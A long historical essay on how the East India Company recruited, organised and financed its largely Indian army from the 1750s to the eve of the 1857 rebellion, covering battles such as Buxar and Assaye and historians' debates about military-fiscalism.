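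The Company could not get enough soldiers from Britain, where the regular army wanted the same men. It paid agents called crimps for each recruit, and they often kidnapped people and locked them up until a ship sailed. Even so, the number of recruits fell from 1,001 in 1754–55 to 202 in 1759–60. Those who reached India were often ill. In a 1757 return of Clive's troops, 14 per cent of the rank and file in the European contingent, which included some Christian Indians, were sick, compared with 3 per cent of the sepoys.

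### The military labour market of north India

The Company could replace these men quickly because north Indian villages had been supplying soldiers for centuries. Dirk Kolff, in the same collection, traces the practice in Hindustan, the plain between the Punjab and Bengal, back to at least the fifteenth century. The monsoon was unreliable and harvests often failed, so peasant families sent some of their sons to earn money as soldiers. Kolff estimates that in the early seventeenth century at least a tenth of the subcontinent's adult men were available for hire as foot-soldiers. A census that the Mughal emperor Akbar ordered in the 1590s listed four million armed footmen in the service of landholders. The Mughals could employ only a fraction of them, and could not disarm the rest because village blacksmiths could make matchlocks, muskets fired with a burning cord.

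A peasant could rarely get work with a distant ruler by himself. He needed a broker, who was at first usually the head of a warrior clan and later an independent recruiter called a jamadar. The jamadar gathered the men, negotiated their terms and led them in battle. His soldiers were loyal to him personally, but he served the ruler under a business contract and might take his men to another ruler who offered better terms. This made rulers dependent on their jamadars, and Kolff thinks the actions of the nawab of Bengal's jamadars largely determined his fate at Plassey in 1757.

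Recruits from one part of Hindustan bathed in a sacred pool at Baksar, a pilgrimage town on the Ganges, to become fearless warriors. Years later, they underwent another rite to shed this warrior nature before returning to the family farm. By the late seventeenth century, "Baksariya" was a common name for a north Indian musketeer. The Company was paying some Baksariyas by the 1710s, and others fought under Clive in 1757. The next year, he raised a battalion in the district around the town. Soldiering was already an established trade there, and he only had to offer better terms than other employers.

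### How large the army was

The East India Company's army grew enormously between 1740 and 1850, but the Company employed far more armed men at the start than the usual figure of about 2,000. That figure is plausible only for regular garrison troops. Bombay alone had 1,593 European and Eurasian soldiers in 1742, according to *Bombay Army*, so a total of 2,000 leaves few for everywhere else. The figure must also exclude the peons, local guards whom the Company hired cheaply. The Company had 3,000 peons on the Madras coast in early 1747, though only 900 had muskets. By 1850, the army is usually put at about 350,000 men, nearly nine in ten of them Indian.

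The growth is clearest between 1763 and 1805. The Company governed from three headquarters, or presidencies, and each had its own army. The encyclopedia entry *Indian Army* gives these figures:

| Presidency army | 1763 | 1805 |
|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 6,680 | 64,000 |
| Madras | 9,000 | 64,000 |
| Bombay | 2,550 | 26,500 |
| Total | 18,230 | 154,500 |

In *The Company's Sword*, a history of these armies, Welsch (2022) also puts the total for 1805 at more than 150,000 and notes that this made the Company's army larger than the British Army.

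The figure of 350,000 for 1850 is harder to confirm. A Victorian gazetteer's table for 1845, described on Victorian Web, lists 235,684 Indian and 13,715 European troops in the Company's service. British Army regiments stationed in India had another 28,000 or so, bringing the total to about 277,500 men, 85 per cent of them Indian. World History Encyclopedia gives nearly the same total for mid-century. The other 70,000 or so in the 350,000 figure probably include new regiments and armed police in the Punjab, which the Company annexed in 1849, and troops that allied states paid for. "Nearly nine in ten" is therefore about right for the Indian share of all the forces in India, while the share in the Company's own army was almost 95 per cent.

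### From recruit to battalion

The Company's first Indian officers were contractors much like the jamadars of the old market, and their recruits were more loyal to them than to the Company. In the 1750s the Company changed the contracts and made clear to each soldier that he served it and was paid by it. An officer who fell out with the Company could no longer count on taking his men with him, as a jamadar could. Johnson gives this change less space than drill, but it may have mattered as much, because drill was of little use if the soldiers might leave with the officer who had recruited them.

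The Company still recruited through villages and families. It sent out recruiting parties when it needed men urgently, but sepoys usually brought in their brothers, nephews and neighbours. A report of 1773 described young villagers turning up at the parade ground every day to ask for work. British officers wanted recruits at least five feet seven inches tall. Few men in Bengal met this standard, so by the 1770s the Bengal Army was recruiting further up the Ganges, where people ate wheat instead of rice. It drew heavily on Awadh, a state whose rulers had built up a supply of peasant soldiers. The Company also enlisted men who might otherwise have fought it, including former raiders from the hills of Bengal, whom it sent to police their homelands.

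Because soldiers chose the recruits, high-caste families could keep the jobs for themselves. Brahmans and Rajputs came to dominate the Bengal Army and pushed out lower-caste men such as the Pasis, who had helped win Clive's battles. British officers believed their own preference for high castes had caused this. Kolff thinks they overestimated their influence, since the same thing had already happened in the army of an Indian ruler, the maharaja of Benares. The Bombay and Madras armies recruited differently. By the 1840s most of Bombay's soldiers were lower-caste Hindus. The Madras infantry had about two Muslims for every three or four Hindus, and the much smaller Madras cavalry was mostly Muslim.

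Recruits learned to load and fire together, to move in formation and to keep their places when the men beside them fell. From 1759 the Company grouped its sepoys into battalions of nine companies of 120 men each. An Indian officer called a subedar led each company. Below him were jemadars (another spelling of jamadar, now a fixed rank), then havildars (sergeants) and naiks (corporals). Welsch points out that the Company took these titles from Indian armies and gave them new meanings. A subedar had previously commanded an independent company, but in a battalion he answered to British officers.

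At first there were few European officers. When the Seven Years War ended in 1763, a battalion had two British commissioned officers and three European sergeant-majors, as well as an Indian "Black Commandant", who probably advised them and maintained ties with the villages that supplied recruits. Even later, European officers made up only one or two per cent of the Company's forces. They nevertheless controlled the army, and an Indian subedar with decades of service ranked below the newest British ensign. Senior British officers did consult the subedar about discipline and the daily running of the regiment, because he knew the men and what they would accept.

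The East India Company's pay attracted sepoys mainly because it usually arrived. In the 1750s a sepoy earned six rupees a month, about twelve shillings. In 1787 a junior British officer in Bengal complained that he could not live on ninety-five. But many Indian rulers paid their soldiers for no more than eight months of the year, and commanders often stole part of that. The Company also gave advances, and from 1762 a sepoy serving overseas could have part of his wages sent to his family. Old and disabled soldiers in the Bengal Army could receive land, which kept them in the recruiting districts, where others could see that the Company rewarded service. The Company sometimes paid late too. IANS's *The Sepoy's Paradox* quotes a complaint from 1805 that regular troops had gone almost five months without pay.

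### Bullocks, grain and camp workers

An army marching inland mainly used bullocks to carry its food and pull its guns. Drivers looked after the animals, grass-cutters found fodder for the cavalry's horses, and bearers carried the sick. In south India sepoys could also bring their families on campaign. Camp followers usually outnumbered the soldiers, often by several to one. Commanders could not buy grain for everyone in advance, so they relied on the Banjaras, travelling traders who brought it on herds of pack bullocks and sold it in the camp market. Indian armies had fed themselves in the same way.

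The Company gradually brought more of this work under its own officials. *Report on the military expenditure*, published in London in 1831, has separate headings for provisions, hired cattle and followers, grain and forage, grass-cutters, boats and the carriage of the sick. After defeating the southern state of Mysore in 1799, the Company also took over the state's herds of draught cattle, which were bred for speed and endurance. British officers thought them the best in India for pulling guns.

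### Troops from allied Indian states

The Company had plenty of infantry but few horsemen. Infantry was cheaper to raise and could hold forts as well as fight in the field, but an army without cavalry could not easily scout or protect its supplies. Indian rulers supplied the horsemen the Company lacked. In 1751–52, Mysore and some of the Marathas, a confederacy of western and central India, joined the Company's candidate for nawab of the Carnatic against his French-backed rival. Like the Tlaxcalans, these allies had their own commanders and could leave.

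The Company later made these arrangements more dependable through subsidiary alliances, under which Indian states paid for troops that the Company commanded. According to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, the Company maintained separate contingents in Hyderabad and Gwalior beside the rulers' own smaller forces. The contingents served an ally in name, but they followed Company officers, so in practice they were another part of the colonial army. Counts of the presidency armies seldom include them, and so understate how many Indian soldiers the Company could use.

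### Kaushik Roy's argument for a hybrid army

In *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia* (2011), the military historian Kaushik Roy argues that the Company combined British institutions with Indian ones. He examines technology, the management of soldiers, and supply, and finds that Indian men, animals and resources were crucial to all three. He rejects the explanation, given in many histories, that the Company won because it brought to India the European "military revolution" of drilled infantry, gunpowder weapons and new forms of organisation.

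The way the Company ran its army largely supports him. Drill, the battalion and the chain of command came from Europe, but recruiting through kin, the Indian ranks, the land grants and the grain markets had Indian precedents. So did some of the weapons. Mysore's soldiers fired rockets at Company troops in the late eighteenth century, and the Company used rockets of its own against the Sikhs at the battle of Sobraon in 1846.

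The Company could not have raised a purely European army of the same size, and a purely Indian one would have had the weakness of the old market, in which a recruiter could sell his men's loyalty. But the Company's main Indian rivals also combined the two traditions, so the combination explains how the Company could build a large army in India better than it explains why that army won.

### Buxar, 1764

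In October 1764 the Company fought three Indian rulers at Buxar: the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II, the nawab of Awadh, and Mir Qasim, whom the Company had removed as nawab of Bengal. The National Army Museum puts the Company's army at about 7,000 and its enemies' at nearly 40,000. The usual breakdown of the Company's army is about 860 Europeans, 5,300 sepoys and 900 Indian horsemen, so about one man in eight was European. Some of the sepoys had mutinied over pay and prize money weeks before, and their commander, Hector Munro, had executed the leaders.

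The allied cavalry attacked the flanks and rear and reached the Company's baggage, but Munro's infantry kept its formation and fired volleys. R. O. Cambridge, a contemporary British writer whom Johnson cites, thought Indian horsemen were reluctant to charge drilled infantry because they might lose their horses, which were most of their wealth. After some hours the nawab retreated with his army over a bridge of boats and destroyed it behind him, stranding many of his own men. The Company lost more than 800 killed and wounded. Estimates of the allied dead start at about 2,000, and the Company captured more than 130 guns. The alliance had begun to break up before the battle. The nawab had just arrested Mir Qasim, and the emperor took little part in the fighting.

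Buxar is good evidence for the value of drill, because both sides used gunpowder weapons and the smaller army won with mostly Indian soldiers. But its disadvantage was smaller than the odds of nearly six to one suggest, because a large part of the 40,000 opposing troops were irregulars and their leaders did not trust one another.

### How Indian states caught up

Indian rulers saw what drilled infantry could do and began raising their own. In *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010), the economic historian Tirthankar Roy finds that they hired so many Europeans that one can no longer separate European from Indian military knowledge in the later eighteenth century. Mysore made cast-iron cannon under European supervision. Mahadji Sindhia, a Maratha ruler, employed a mercenary from Savoy, Benoît de Boigne, to raise battalions on the European model. Many of the recruits came from the same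 Hindustani villages as the Company's sepoys. According to Kaushik Roy, the Sindhia artillery used the Gribeauval system, the French scheme for lighter guns with standard parts.

The Company never had much of a lead in muskets. Johnson thinks the Indian matchlock fired faster than the European flintlock, although the usual view is the reverse. In the 1750s the Company had better field guns, which were light enough to move during a battle, while many Indian cannon were fixed or used ammunition that fitted no other gun. The Company had lost that advantage by 1803.

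The battle of Assaye, on 23 September 1803, shows how much had changed. Arthur Wellesley, later Duke of Wellington, attacked the combined armies of Mahadji's successor and the raja of Berar with about 4,500 regular troops and some 20 guns. His regulars were two British infantry battalions, one regiment of British dragoons, five battalions of Madras sepoys and three regiments of Indian cavalry. Allied horsemen from Mysore and a friendly Maratha ruler guarded his rear. The opposing army had about 11,000 drilled infantry under a Hanoverian officer, Anthony Pohlmann, and about 100 guns. It also had many irregular infantry and perhaps 30,000 or more irregular cavalry, most of whom did little.

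Wellesley crossed a river to attack from the side. Pohlmann turned his whole line to meet him, which only well-drilled troops could do under such pressure. The Maratha guns then killed so many of Wellesley's gunners and bullocks that he had to send his infantry forward without artillery. They took the guns with bayonets. On the right, one of the British battalions advanced by mistake towards the fortified village of Assaye and lost most of its men before the cavalry rescued it. Some Maratha gunners who had lain down among the dead got up and fired into the backs of the troops who had passed them. Wellesley had to capture part of the line again before Pohlmann's infantry withdrew.

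The Company's side lost about 430 killed and more than 1,100 wounded, over a third of the regulars engaged. At Buxar it had lost about an eighth. Maratha losses are uncertain, but are commonly estimated at about 1,200 dead, several times as many wounded, and nearly all the guns. The battles differed in other ways, including Wellesley's choice to attack a strong position, but the Company's heavier losses are what one would expect if the two sides had become more alike.

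The Company's remaining advantages lay mostly in how it held its army together. Tirthankar Roy doubts that it fielded larger armies than its opponents in the decisive battles, but he is confident that regular soldiers made up a larger share of its forces. At Assaye, drilled infantry made up perhaps a quarter or less of the Maratha army. The Maratha regulars also depended on foreign officers who had come for the money. When war broke out in 1803, the Company offered to pay British subjects who left Maratha service, and many left, so battalions lost their commanders just before they had to fight. A Company officer who changed sides stood to lose his career, his pension and a home in Britain. Few Indian rulers could offer their European officers anything similar, and fewer could keep paying a regular army through a long war.

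### Why men joined and why they left

Sepoys left almost no writing of their own, so historians have to infer their motives from what they did. Welsch treats even the best-known sepoy memoir, Sita Ram's *From Sepoy to Subedar*, as of doubtful origin. She instead studies unusual careers and moments of disobedience, because British officials recorded what soldiers had asked for in these cases. Her method tells us much less about men who served quietly for twenty years and went home with a plot of land than about those who caused trouble.

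Pay, pensions and the respect that soldiers enjoyed in their villages all attracted recruits. Some men also wanted to advance. In *The Sepoy's Oath*, the chapter on recruits in the south, Welsch argues that the first Indian officers saw the Company as a way around established political and social hierarchies. The most successful, Muhammad Yusuf Khan, rose to command the Company's sepoys in the south and to govern the district of Madurai. In the 1760s he tried to make himself its independent ruler, but the Company and the nawab of Arcot besieged him, and the nawab hanged him in 1764. Company officials had disliked such ambitions from the start, and they soon closed off the ways an Indian officer might gain real power.

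Men who could not rise in the Company's army could still take their training elsewhere. In 1797 a subedar named Madar Khan left the garrison at Ongole, north of Madras. Its European commander had imprisoned a local Muslim holy man, and Madar Khan thought this so unjust that he believed he no longer owed the Company his service. He persuaded several dozen sepoys to desert with him to Hyderabad, which gave him higher pay and a promotion. His experience in the Company's army had made him more valuable to its competitors. Cambridge University Press tells the story in a blog post introducing Welsch's book. The episode suggests that sepoys saw service as a bargain with obligations on both sides, which an employer's conduct could end.

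The Company demanded him back, and Hyderabad eventually handed him over for execution. The Company used its growing power over Indian states to stop them from hiring its deserters, and each state it conquered left dissatisfied sepoys one fewer army to join. By the early nineteenth century, many more men in Hindustan wanted military work than could find it. Kolff sees this as the Company's real break with the past. For centuries, north Indian soldiers had bargained over their terms and moved on if they disliked them. Once the Company was almost the only employer, a sepoy had to accept its terms or go home to the farm, and his officers called any attempt to bargain mutiny.

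## How Indian taxes and credit paid for the conquest of India

By 1805 the East India Company had more than 150,000 soldiers to pay, and its sepoys had enlisted largely because it usually paid them. Little of the money came from Britain. The Company taxed the parts of India it had already conquered, borrowed against those taxes, and spent the proceeds on an army that conquered more. This way of building a state, in which taxes pay for an army that secures more taxes, is called military-fiscalism. Peers, in *Between Mars and Mammon*, says that in British India the army had first claim on the treasury, and that officials thought a war could make a profit. A war in India might bring new provinces to tax, whereas European wars often ended with the old borders restored. Peers thinks these hopes of profit were mostly illusory, but officials remembered the windfalls that had followed Plassey and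 Buxar.

### Plassey and the taxes of Bengal

Siraj ud-Daula, the young nawab of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756, and Clive took it back early the next year. The Jagat Seths, bankers who handled much of Bengal's tax money, feared for their wealth under Siraj, and Mir Jafar, one of his senior commanders, wanted his throne. They agreed with the Company to replace Siraj with Mir Jafar. In return, Mir Jafar promised about a million pounds in compensation to the Company and large gifts to its officers.

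The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar called Plassey, fought in June 1757, "a transaction, not a battle". Clive had about 3,000 men, 900 of them Europeans. The Dutch traveller J. S. Stavorinus, whom Tirthankar Roy cites, put the nawab's army at 50,000 foot soldiers and 18,000 horsemen, but Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators kept most of them out of the fighting.

Mir Jafar's money could reward an army, but the Company needed a yearly income to keep one. It got that income after Buxar, when in August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa. Bérubé (2020) points out in *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* that the Company also took on the judicial and military duties of a territorial government.

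Revenue grew slowly at first, and the famine of 1770 destroyed some of the early gains. But by about 1790 the Company was collecting more than £5 million a year from Bengal, compared with about £2 million under the last independent nawab. Some of this money paid for armies elsewhere. According to Peers, Bengal sent more than £20 million to Madras and Bombay between 1815 and 1829. Their accounts show about £400,000 less than Bengal reported sending, and nobody explained the difference.

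### What the army cost around 1800

Roy's figures can be used to estimate a rough budget for 1800, though the army's share of revenue and the size of the debt have to be taken from a few years earlier. The Company's Indian revenue in 1800 was about £8 million. Direct military spending took 81 per cent of revenue in 1796–97, and the same share in 1800 would be £6.5 million. The Company's interest-bearing debt was 120 per cent of a year's revenue in 1793 and rising, so by 1800 it was probably at least £9.6 million. Interest rates in India were about 10 per cent a year, twice the rate in England, so the interest would have been nearly £1 million. That would have left about £500,000 for tax collectors, judges and everything else.

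The second column repeats the exercise for the end of the Maratha wars.

| £ million | About 1800 | About 1819 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 8 | 13 |
| Army | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Debt | at least 9.6 | 26–39 |
| Interest | about 1 | 1.6–2.6 |
| Left for everything else | about 0.5 | 2–3 |

The Company spent about £2 million more on its army in 1819 than in 1800, but the army's share of revenue fell from 81 to 65 per cent. Revenue had grown faster than military spending, as the cycle of conquest and taxation was supposed to ensure. But debt had grown faster than revenue. It passed 300 per cent of a year's revenue in 1809 and was still at 200 per cent in 1833. The Company therefore had to borrow for each war before it could tax the territory it won.

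Conquest paid for a larger army, but it did not make the Company a profitable business. The directors in London expected Indian taxes to cover the cost of government and leave a surplus to finance trade. Instead, trading profits subsidised the government, and between 1815 and 1830 they paid off 22 per cent of the debt that the Company had registered in Britain. The Company also did not manage its money especially well. It had no common treasury and no true budget, and in 1825 the accountant general in Madras had to base his estimates on accounts three years old.

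### Why the Company gained revenue while its rivals lost it

Other Indian states also spent most of their money on soldiers. The Peshwa, the minister at Poona (now Pune) who nominally led the Marathas, spent about 80 per cent of his revenue on soldiers around 1780. Roy therefore counts a state as a successful case of military-fiscalism only if it spent heavily on war and its revenue also grew, and he thinks the Company alone managed both.

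| Yearly revenue, £ million | 1764–70 | 1792–1800 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company territories | 3 (1764) | 8 (1800) | 13 (1818) |
| Peshwa | 4 (1764) | 4 (1800) | 1.6 (1818) |
| Mysore | 0.8 (1770) | 2.8 (1792) | 0.4 (1799, the part left as a kingdom) |

He also estimates that the revenue of all Indian states other than the Company fell from £38 million in 1707 to between £14 million and £21 million in 1800. These totals are conjectural. The 1707 figure comes from a British writer of 1772, and a modern estimate for 1667 is only £26 million. Revenue had fallen by 1800 on either estimate, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

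Roy explains the difference partly by land. The Company held Bengal and drew tribute from Awadh, the two richest regions of India. The floodplains of the Ganges could yield perhaps four times as much per acre as the dry interior, and a ruler who collected more tax from each square mile spent less on policing and administering the land that produced it. The Company collected £52 per square mile from Bengal in 1795, while the ruler of what remained of Mysore after 1799 collected £14. In a fuller set of figures for 1853, Bengal yielded £72 per square mile, Hyderabad £19 and the Punjab £12, although tax per person varied less. By 1853 the Company had been collecting taxes in Bengal for nearly ninety years, so the gap partly reflects how heavily it taxed, as well as how fertile the soil was.

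How the Company's rivals raised money also mattered. The Marathas started from poor country in the western Deccan, the dry plateau of central India, and lived partly on tribute from richer regions to the north. Their commanders kept outposts there, paid their own troops from local revenue and sent part of the rest home. This worked while the Marathas kept expanding. In 1761 an Afghan army and its Indian allies defeated them at Panipat, north of Delhi, and checked their expansion. The commanders began to keep the tribute for themselves, and the home territories could not support the army on their own. In Mysore, Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan tried to collect taxes directly from the cultivators, but they had to work through hereditary village officers whom they did not trust and could not remove. In his regulations, Tipu reminded his tax officials that God considered a liar the companion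 of Satan, which suggests that he had few better ways to control them.

Most Indian rulers had long paid military commanders by assigning them the taxes of a district. A ruler who needed more soldiers had to give away more districts, so a long war reduced the revenue he controlled. This system also gave commanders a reason to protect their own men, since they paid for them, and at Panipat the Maratha commanders took account only of the troops under their own command. The Pindaris, horsemen who fought alongside the Marathas for plunder, owned their horses and got no compensation if they lost them. They were useful for raids and for chasing a beaten enemy, but they had little reason to charge disciplined infantry.

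The Company changed the bargain with Bengal's *zamindars*, landlords who collected tax from the peasants and passed most of it on to the ruler. Under the nawabs, an official might bring armed men to a landlord who failed to pay, but the landlord seldom lost his estate unless he was disloyal. From the 1770s the Company accepted the landlords as hereditary owners and made it easier for them to sell or mortgage their land. In return they had to pay their tax in full, or the Company could auction their estates. Philip Francis, a member of the Company's governing council in Bengal, thought only the fear of a sale was likely to make them pay.

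In 1793 the Permanent Settlement applied these terms generally and fixed the tax demand for good. The wave of auctions that followed broke up large estates and brought new owners into the landlord class. Within a few years, Roy writes, the landlords who had kept soldiers were gone. The Company could do this because, as an outsider, it had no old military families to reward, and its officials came from a Europe where governments had already been taking taxation out of private hands.

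Roy attributes the whole rise in Bengal's revenue to the Company's success in taking more from the landlords, since the land was not producing more. The timing fits only part of his argument, because revenue had passed £5 million by about 1790, before the general settlement and the great wave of auctions. Earlier sales and the Company's own soldiers must have caused much of the increase. Saleable property may have done more to keep the revenue dependable afterwards, which was what lenders cared about, than to raise it.

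### Explanations that Roy rejects

Some historians argue that the Company won because Indian merchants and bankers took its side. Roy answers that Indian rulers depended just as heavily on private lenders. He adds that merchants and the Company often distrusted each other, and that nobody has shown how a rich merchant class wins a battle. He thinks the causation mostly runs the other way, with bankers supporting whichever state looked stable.

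Roy is also not persuaded that Europeans won because they knew more about war, since rivals who had acquired the same knowledge still lost. He dismisses the idea that Europeans won by being more devious, because ancient Indian manuals of government had recommended intrigue as a weapon. The useful question is why Indian rulers could not afford to keep more regular soldiers.

Geography alone cannot explain the outcome either. The nawabs of Bengal and Awadh held the same fertile land before the Company did, and they gave way to Marathas, Afghans or Europeans. In the published version of his article (2013), Roy attributes the Company's success to a combination of taxable resources, its rivals' strategies and its own choice of institutions. That makes the theory harder to test, because no other state had the same combination. Bengal under the nawabs is the closest comparison, and it suggests that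 rich land was not enough.

### What the bankers did

An army on campaign needed coins at a particular place on a particular day, but the Company's taxes arrived in instalments, often hundreds of miles away. Sending silver under guard was slow and expensive. For a fee, an Indian banking house with branches in several cities could hand over coins near the army and accept a bill that the Company's treasury would pay elsewhere. This was quicker because only the bill had to travel. During the campaigns of Governor-General Richard Wellesley, from 1798 to 1805, the banking houses of Benares moved much of the government's money this way, according to Peers. Moneychangers were also necessary because more than eighty kinds of rupee circulated in Bengal alone, and the army used a different one from most merchants.

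Bankers also lent the Company money. The Company raised about 90 per cent of its war finance in India, but not all of that money came from Indians. European firms in Calcutta, called agency houses, took deposits from the Company's officers and officials. Lord Combermere, who commanded the army that captured the fortress of Bharatpur in 1826, put £60,000 of prize money into one of them. Indian lenders often preferred to put their money into internal trade, private moneylending or land. The Company had to compete with these investments, and when money was short it competed with the agency houses too.

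Other merchants supplied the troops. For the war of 1803, labour contractors in Bombay quickly gathered carpenters and blacksmiths to build gun carriages. Parsi merchants, from a community of Persian descent, contracted to supply food, and ships brought rice from Bengal. Contractors took much of the risk. *Pacification and Patronage in the Maratha Deccan, 1803–1818* (2016) mentions one who asked for 300 rupees, or relief from his monthly tax on drugs, to cover a loss in the campaign of 1817–18. The Company refused, saying he should bear the consequences if his carts were bad or could not keep up with the army.

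The bankers lent to the Company for ordinary commercial reasons. It paid high interest, and its tax revenue was growing. Its courts would hear contract disputes, and its ports gave merchants access to overseas trade. The Maratha states were riskier borrowers. In the 1760s debt payments already took about a third of the Peshwa's net income. During the wars of 1803 and 1817 the Maratha states borrowed by mortgaging the right to grant land, which gave away future revenue. The Company's debt payments fell from nearly 20 per cent of revenue to 12 per cent in the decade of the last Maratha war.

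### Making Indian rulers pay for Company troops

The Company could also make an ally pay. The rich states of north India were militarily weak, and by the mid-eighteenth century they were already paying the Marathas or Afghans to leave them alone or to protect them from worse attackers. Roy describes this as a market for protection, which the Company entered as one more seller. A ruler who paid for Company troops under a subsidiary alliance also gave up an independent foreign policy. The Company got more soldiers without paying for them from its own taxes, and the ruler had less money for an army that might oppose the Company.

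The nawab of Awadh suffered most from paying the Company for defence. Between 1786 and 1792 his payments averaged about 74 per cent of his revenue, which on Roy's figures was around half a million pounds a year. He could no longer afford a serious army, and he lost control of many local tax collectors. Company officials then cited his weakness as a reason to take over his government. One British writer claimed that without the Company's sepoys the nawab could not have collected a rupee. The British later justified annexing Awadh by pointing to its bankruptcy, which the alliance had helped cause.

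In December 1802 the Peshwa accepted similar terms in the Treaty of Bassein. Holkar, a rival Maratha ruler, had driven him from Poona, and he needed an army to get back. According to the essay *The Marquess Wellesley, K.G. in India, 1798-1805*, he would permanently receive six battalions of infantry in return for districts worth about £250,000 a year, fight no war without the Company's consent, and let the Company supervise his treaties. The districts were worth only about a sixteenth of his reported revenue, but he had given up the power to decide whom to fight. Company troops brought him back to Poona in May 1803. Sindhia and the raja of Berar rejected the treaty and were soon at war with the Company, while Holkar stayed out.

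Tribute was useful to the Company but did not pay for most of its army. In 1795 the Company raised at least two thirds of its income inside its own territory, whereas half or less of the cash that reached the Peshwa's treasury came from land tax. The Peshwa therefore had much more to lose when tributaries stopped paying. Subsidiary alliances probably helped the Company more by preventing wars than by bringing in money, because each ally was one fewer enemy with an army of his own.

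### Buying Sindhia's officers in 1803

By 1803 the Company and the Marathas were the only powers left with a realistic chance of dominating India (Pemble 2009, *Resources and Techniques in the Second Maratha War*). The Company had crushed Mysore and made the rulers of Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad dependent on it. The Maratha leader Sindhia controlled Delhi and the Mughal emperor, and his drilled infantry was good enough to inflict heavy casualties on the Company at Assaye.

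Cooper (2005), in *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, argues that the outcome of the war with the Marathas depended as much on finance, diplomacy and intelligence as on fighting. He describes a South Asian military economy in which every power bought soldiers, officers, guns, horses and transport from much the same suppliers. According to RUSI's review of the book, Cooper thinks the main benefit of European drill was that it made men and equipment interchangeable, and that it gave neither side a clear advantage. A battalion that Sindhia had trained in the European style could serve the Company with little retraining, and an officer who knew one army could work in the other.

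Sindhia's regular army was especially vulnerable because its command was already weak. Benoît de Boigne, who had built it, left in 1795. Sindhia and many of the officers, both Indian and European, did not trust de Boigne's successor, a Frenchman named Pierre Cuillier-Perron. In August 1803 the Company proclaimed its offer to British subjects in Maratha service and extended similar terms to other Europeans and to Indian soldiers. Perron gave up his command and crossed to the British in September. Lucan, an officer who had recently left Sindhia's army, guided the attackers into the fortress of Aligarh. At Agra some of the Maratha sepoys changed sides and joined the Company.

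The index to Cooper's book has entries for these officers' pension records, divided Maratha command, and Company intelligence inside Sindhia's camp. According to RUSI's reviewer, Cooper concludes that espionage, bribery and arranged defections were ultimately decisive. Gerard Lake, who commanded the Company's northern army, gave this view some support. Sindhia's infantry fought hard at Laswari in November without most of its old officers, and Lake wrote afterwards that the result would have been very doubtful if French officers had still commanded it.

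Bribery made Sindhia's army easier to defeat and probably shortened the war, but the Company still had to fight. At Laswari, many of Sindhia's men kept fighting after their officers had left, and Lake beat them only after heavy loss of life. At Assaye, the Company won even though Pohlmann was still in command. The Company's offers were believable because it already had a large revenue and a record of paying pensions.

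The Company kept buying support after the battles. *Pacification and Patronage in the Maratha Deccan, 1803–1818* describes how the Company offered rewards to loyal local leaders and bands of horsemen, used troops from allied princes, and negotiated with armed men still holding forts. People who had supplied military intelligence received more of the Company's pensions than any other group.

### Whether money came before victory

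When the Company won at Plassey in 1757, it did not yet have a large Indian revenue. It won because the nawab's commanders and bankers turned against him, and it collected its reward afterwards. This does not fit well with Roy's claim that bankers follow success, because the Jagat Seths backed the Company before it had shown that it could govern anything larger than a port. They had not chosen the Company as Bengal's next government, and may have expected to control Mir Jafar and remain as necessary to him as they had been to his predecessor.

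Bengal's revenue did not bring immediate victory either. The Company had been collecting it for more than a decade when the Marathas forced one of its armies to surrender at Wadgaon in 1779, and Mysore inflicted further defeats soon after. The Company began winning most of its important wars only in the 1790s. By then it was collecting about twice as much revenue as the Peshwa, so its financial advantage clearly came before its victories in the last Maratha wars.

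The losing states often lost their revenue after they were defeated, whereas Roy suggests that they ran short of money first. Mysore's revenue more than tripled between 1770 and 1792, and it collapsed only after the Company and its allies had defeated Tipu and divided his land. The Peshwa's reported revenue was the same in 1800 as in 1764, despite decades of war, and he too lost most of his income after he lost territory. Roy could reply that rulers controlled little of the revenue counted in these totals, and his evidence about independent commanders supports this. But the revenue figures alone do not show that these states were running out of money before they lost.

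Money helped the Company most after a defeat. When the Company lost at Wadgaon, its officials in Bengal still had tax revenue and lenders, so they could send another army. The Peshwa could not do the same after 1803, when he no longer received tribute from the north and a Company force was stationed in his capital.

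## The 1857 rebellion, when the soldiers turned on the Company

In May 1857 the sepoys of the Bengal Army, the largest of the East India Company's three armies, began to rebel. Within about six weeks the British had lost Delhi and much of the Ganges plain. The rebellion shows clearly what a conqueror risks by relying on the conquered. Tens of thousands of trained soldiers refused to serve the Company at almost the same time, and many of them offered to serve its enemies.

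### Vellore and Barrackpore

The first serious warning came from the Madras Army. In 1806, new dress rules banned caste marks on parade, required sepoys to shave their chins, and introduced a turban that looked to them like a European hat. On 10 July, sepoys seized the fort at Vellore, where the Company also kept the sons of Tipu Sultan. An Indian school text, NIOS's *Revolt of 1857 and Reforms in the Indian Army*, puts British casualties at more than 150 killed or wounded. British cavalry from Arcot retook the fort the same day and killed several hundred sepoys. The Company then withdrew the rules and recalled the governor of Madras.

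In November 1824 a Bengal regiment at Barrackpore, near Calcutta, refused to march to the war in Burma. The men could not get bullocks to carry their kit, and many feared that they would have to travel by sea, since a high-caste Hindu could lose his standing at home by doing so. The commander-in-chief, Edward Paget, had artillery fired on them and disbanded the regiment. The Company had British troops within a few hours' reach of Barrackpore, but in 1857 it had none that close over most of the Ganges plain.

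### What the Bengal sepoys had against the Company

A Bengal sepoy earned seven rupees a month in 1857, one rupee more than in the 1750s, and spent about half of it on flour, lentils, firewood and tobacco. *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001) argues that grievances about the job were the essential cause of the mutiny. Indian soldiers were promoted by seniority, so an able man could wait decades for a post with little authority. Ambitious British officers looked for better-paid posts on the staff or in civil administration, and fewer of those who stayed bothered to learn their men's language.

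In 1856 the Company made matters worse by annexing Awadh, where many of its sepoys came from, and by passing the General Service Enlistment Act, which obliged new recruits to serve overseas. Imy notes in *Faithful Fighters* that this obligation threatened the caste identity of men from some communities. Serving soldiers could still refuse to go overseas, but they had expected to pass their places on to sons and nephews, who could not.

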